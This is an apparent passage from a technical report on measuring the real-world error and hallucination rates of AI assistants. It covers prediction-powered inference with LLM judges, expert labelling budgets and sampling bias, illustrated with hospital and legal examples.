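All of this requires knowing the real mix of question types, but estimating it takes little work because nobody has to mark any answers. In the example, if someone correctly sorted 200 random real queries by type, estimating the shares from that sample would by itself add an uncertainty of only about one percentage point either side of the 17%. Measuring the error rate for each type takes much more work.

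### Borrowing a ratio from an earlier model

A company that already has a model in use could skip the question types. It could compare that model's test score with its real error rate, then assume that the same relationship holds for a new model.

Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with a version of this correction. For each kind of disallowed content, they fitted a line relating earlier models' results on deliberately hard prompts to their rates in real use, with both on logarithmic scales, and then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. Simulation was closer for six of the nine kinds of content, including all four whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The lines were fitted to little data, because the study covered only three earlier models.

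The 2025 figures for OpenAI's models show that a borrowed ratio can fail badly. o3 made major errors on 22% of ChatGPT prompts, a little under half its 46% error rate on SimpleQA. Applying that ratio to gpt-5-thinking would have predicted major errors in about 19% of its answers, but the actual rate was 4.8%. A borrowed ratio may be adequate for a minor update to the same product, but a buyer shouldn't use one to compare different models.

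### Combining an LLM judge with a few expert marks

Someone who has real queries but can't afford to have experts mark many answers can use prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. An LLM judge marks the answers to a large number of real queries. Experts and the judge both mark a smaller random sample, which shows how far off the judge is on average. The estimate of the real error rate is

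$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(y_j - \hat{y}_j\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is 1 if the judge flags an answer and 0 if it doesn't, and $y$ is the expert's mark on the same scale. $N$ is the number of answers that only the judge marks, and $n$ is the number that both the judge and the expert mark.

Suppose a judge flags 9% of 10,000 answers at a hospital, and pharmacists and the judge both check another 500. The pharmacists find errors in 25 of those answers and the judge flags 45, so the judge's rate is 20/500, or 4 percentage points, higher. Subtracting 4 points from 9% gives a corrected estimate of 5%.

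The method does not require a good judge. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain that a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When experts mark only a small fraction of the answers, adding the judge improves precision only if

$$\text{Var}(\hat{y}) < 2\,\text{Cov}(y, \hat{y})$$

where the left side measures how much the judge's marks vary, and the covariance on the right measures how closely they follow the experts' marks.

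The hospital's judge can fail this condition even if it seems accurate. Suppose it catches 85% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, as in the earlier example of marking errors. The left side of the condition is then 0.082 and the right side is 0.076. Adding the judge's 10,000 marks to the 500 expert marks makes the estimate slightly less precise, widening the margin of error from 1.9 points either way to about 2.1. Real errors are so rare here that false alarms make up more than half of the judge's flags.

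*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much influence the judge gets. If the judge's marks are uninformative, the method relies almost entirely on the experts. In the hospital example, it would give the judge a little under half its full influence and reduce the margin to about 1.5 points. The hospital would need about 770 expert marks to get the same margin without the judge.

A pilot on difficult synthetic questions would exaggerate the benefit. If the same judge marked answers to a set on which 30% were wrong, even the basic method would reduce the margin from 4.0 points to 2.6. A company that budgeted from that result would hire too few experts for its real queries.

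### Why real queries are still necessary

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's mistakes but doesn't correct for the choice of questions. If the expert-labeled and judge-labeled samples both come from a synthetic set, the result is a more precise estimate of the error rate on that set. Song and colleagues say the method needs expert labels on a representative part of the target population.

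Using real queries for the judge's marks and synthetic ones for the experts' doesn't work either. Suppose the judge flags 9% of answers to real queries, but only 5% of all those answers are wrong. On the synthetic set, the judge flags 29% and the experts find 30% wrong, so the formula adds 1 point to the 9% and gives 10%, double the true rate. This can happen even if the judge is equally accurate on both sets, because it raises more false alarms when more answers are right. In that case, the correction for judge error that Lee and colleagues use would give 5%, because it allows the share of wrong answers to differ between the sets.

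The sample of conversations that experts mark must also be free of selection bias. If people with frightening symptoms are less likely to share their conversations, and the assistant hallucinates more often in those conversations, every method will underestimate the hallucination rate, including one that uses only expert marks. Collecting more conversations from people who agree to share them would not correct this bias.

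A subtler mistake is to use the same expert-marked answers both to improve the judge and to correct for its errors. A hospital might revise its judge's instructions until the judge agrees with the pharmacists on 500 answers, then use those 500 to calculate the correction. The judge will look more accurate on them than it is on other answers, so the correction will be too small and the margin of error too narrow. The hospital should use a separate set of marked answers for each step.

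### How many answers do experts have to mark?

For a random sample of independent queries, the number of answers needed to measure an error rate $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, is approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

The hours in this table are based on an assumed 20 minutes of expert time per answer. This is consistent with the Canadian legal test, where each reference answer took 15 to 23 minutes to write.

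| Error rate | Margin either way | Answers | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 5 points | 220 | 70 |
| 17% | 2 points | 1,400 | 450 |
| 5% | 1 point | 1,800 | 610 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI on 202 questions and found a hallucination rate of 17%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many answers. Having two experts mark each answer would double the hours spent marking.

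These margins cover only chance variation in which questions are sampled. A test with 100,000 synthetic questions could measure the error rate on such questions to within a quarter of a percentage point, and that rate could still differ from the rate in real use by ten points.

Real queries also come in clusters, since one lawyer may ask ten questions about the same case. Suppose 300 people each contribute ten queries, and the errors in one person's answers have a correlation of 0.1. The 3,000 queries then give about as precise an estimate as 1,600 independent ones. A tester can avoid most of this loss of precision by taking one or two queries from each person, but the estimate must then give more weight to people who ask more often.

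Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real queries before releasing a RAG system. This is good advice for finding gaps in a test, because a type of question that makes up 7.5% of use has only about a 2% chance of being absent from a random sample of 50 queries. But 100 queries are too few to measure an error rate well.

### A workable design

A hospital whose staff ask an assistant 10,000 questions a month could combine these methods. It would first get consent to use a sample of real queries and have a model sort them by type. Pharmacists would then mark 500 randomly chosen answers, and an LLM judge would mark the rest. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference would measure an error rate of about 5% to within roughly 1.5 points.

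The pharmacists could narrow the margin by concentrating on the answers most likely to be wrong. If they marked 250 of the roughly 900 answers that the judge flagged and 250 of the others, then weighted the two groups by their real sizes, the margin would fall to about 1.2 points. That figure is rough, because they would expect to find only about two errors among the 250 unflagged answers. The method is valid only if every answer has some chance of being selected and the hospital knows that chance.

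Five hundred answers would almost certainly not include an error that occurs once in 10,000. To estimate the rate of such rare errors, the hospital needs a synthetic set aimed at known dangers, such as doses for infants. It can then multiply the assistant's failure rate on that set by the frequency of the dangerous situation in real use, as in the earlier example of trap questions. The frequency is the weakest part of this estimate, because if a search of 10,000 queries finds only ten such situations, the true frequency could plausibly be half or nearly double that. But the ten real cases are good models for the synthetic questions, and using them makes it more likely that the assistant fails equally often on both kinds.

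Before switching to a new model, the hospital should publish a forecast of its error rate, both overall and for each type of question. It could make this forecast by running a deployment simulation on recent queries. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, but later concluded that using only the latest ones might have been better. The hospital should also set the marking rules in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the forecast.

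After release, pharmacists would mark a fresh sample and compare the results. Williams and colleagues recommend checking whether any new kind of failure appeared, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was. The rates by type help explain an inaccurate forecast. If only the overall rate was wrong, the mix of questions had changed. If the rates by type were wrong, the replayed queries probably differed from live ones in wording or conditions, or the marking had changed.

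Confidentiality limits who can mark answers to real queries. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information automatically and reported only totals, but deleting names doesn't always make a query anonymous. The safest arrangement is for the hospital's own staff to mark the answers and for an outside auditor to check a few on site. Consent can still distort the sample. Suppose 60% of users agree, and 4% of the answers they receive are wrong. If the error rate for the other users is twice as high, the overall rate is 5.6%. The hospital could automatically count the types of question all users ask and reweight the sample to match, but this wouldn't help if refusers asked harder questions within each type.

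Marking also takes more time than many small organisations can spare. At 20 minutes each, 500 answers would take about 170 hours, which a five-lawyer firm is unlikely to spend. A vendor could do the marking once, using queries from many consenting customers, and publish an error rate for each type of query. Each firm could then weight those rates by its own mix of queries. Both conditions for reweighting would be much easier to meet than with a synthetic set, because the marked questions would come from people doing similar work.

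Real use also changes after the rate is measured. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) proposes measuring how much users' prompts differ from those used to fine-tune a model, and comparing that difference with the model's performance. A hospital could use similar measures as a warning that its sample is out of date. If only the mix of question types has changed, it can update the estimate without marking any new answers.

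To detect other changes, pharmacists could check 100 randomly chosen answers each month and investigate if they find ten or more errors. If the true error rate were 5%, this would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. It would catch a rise to 15% about 94% of the time, but a rise to 7.5% only about a fifth of the time.
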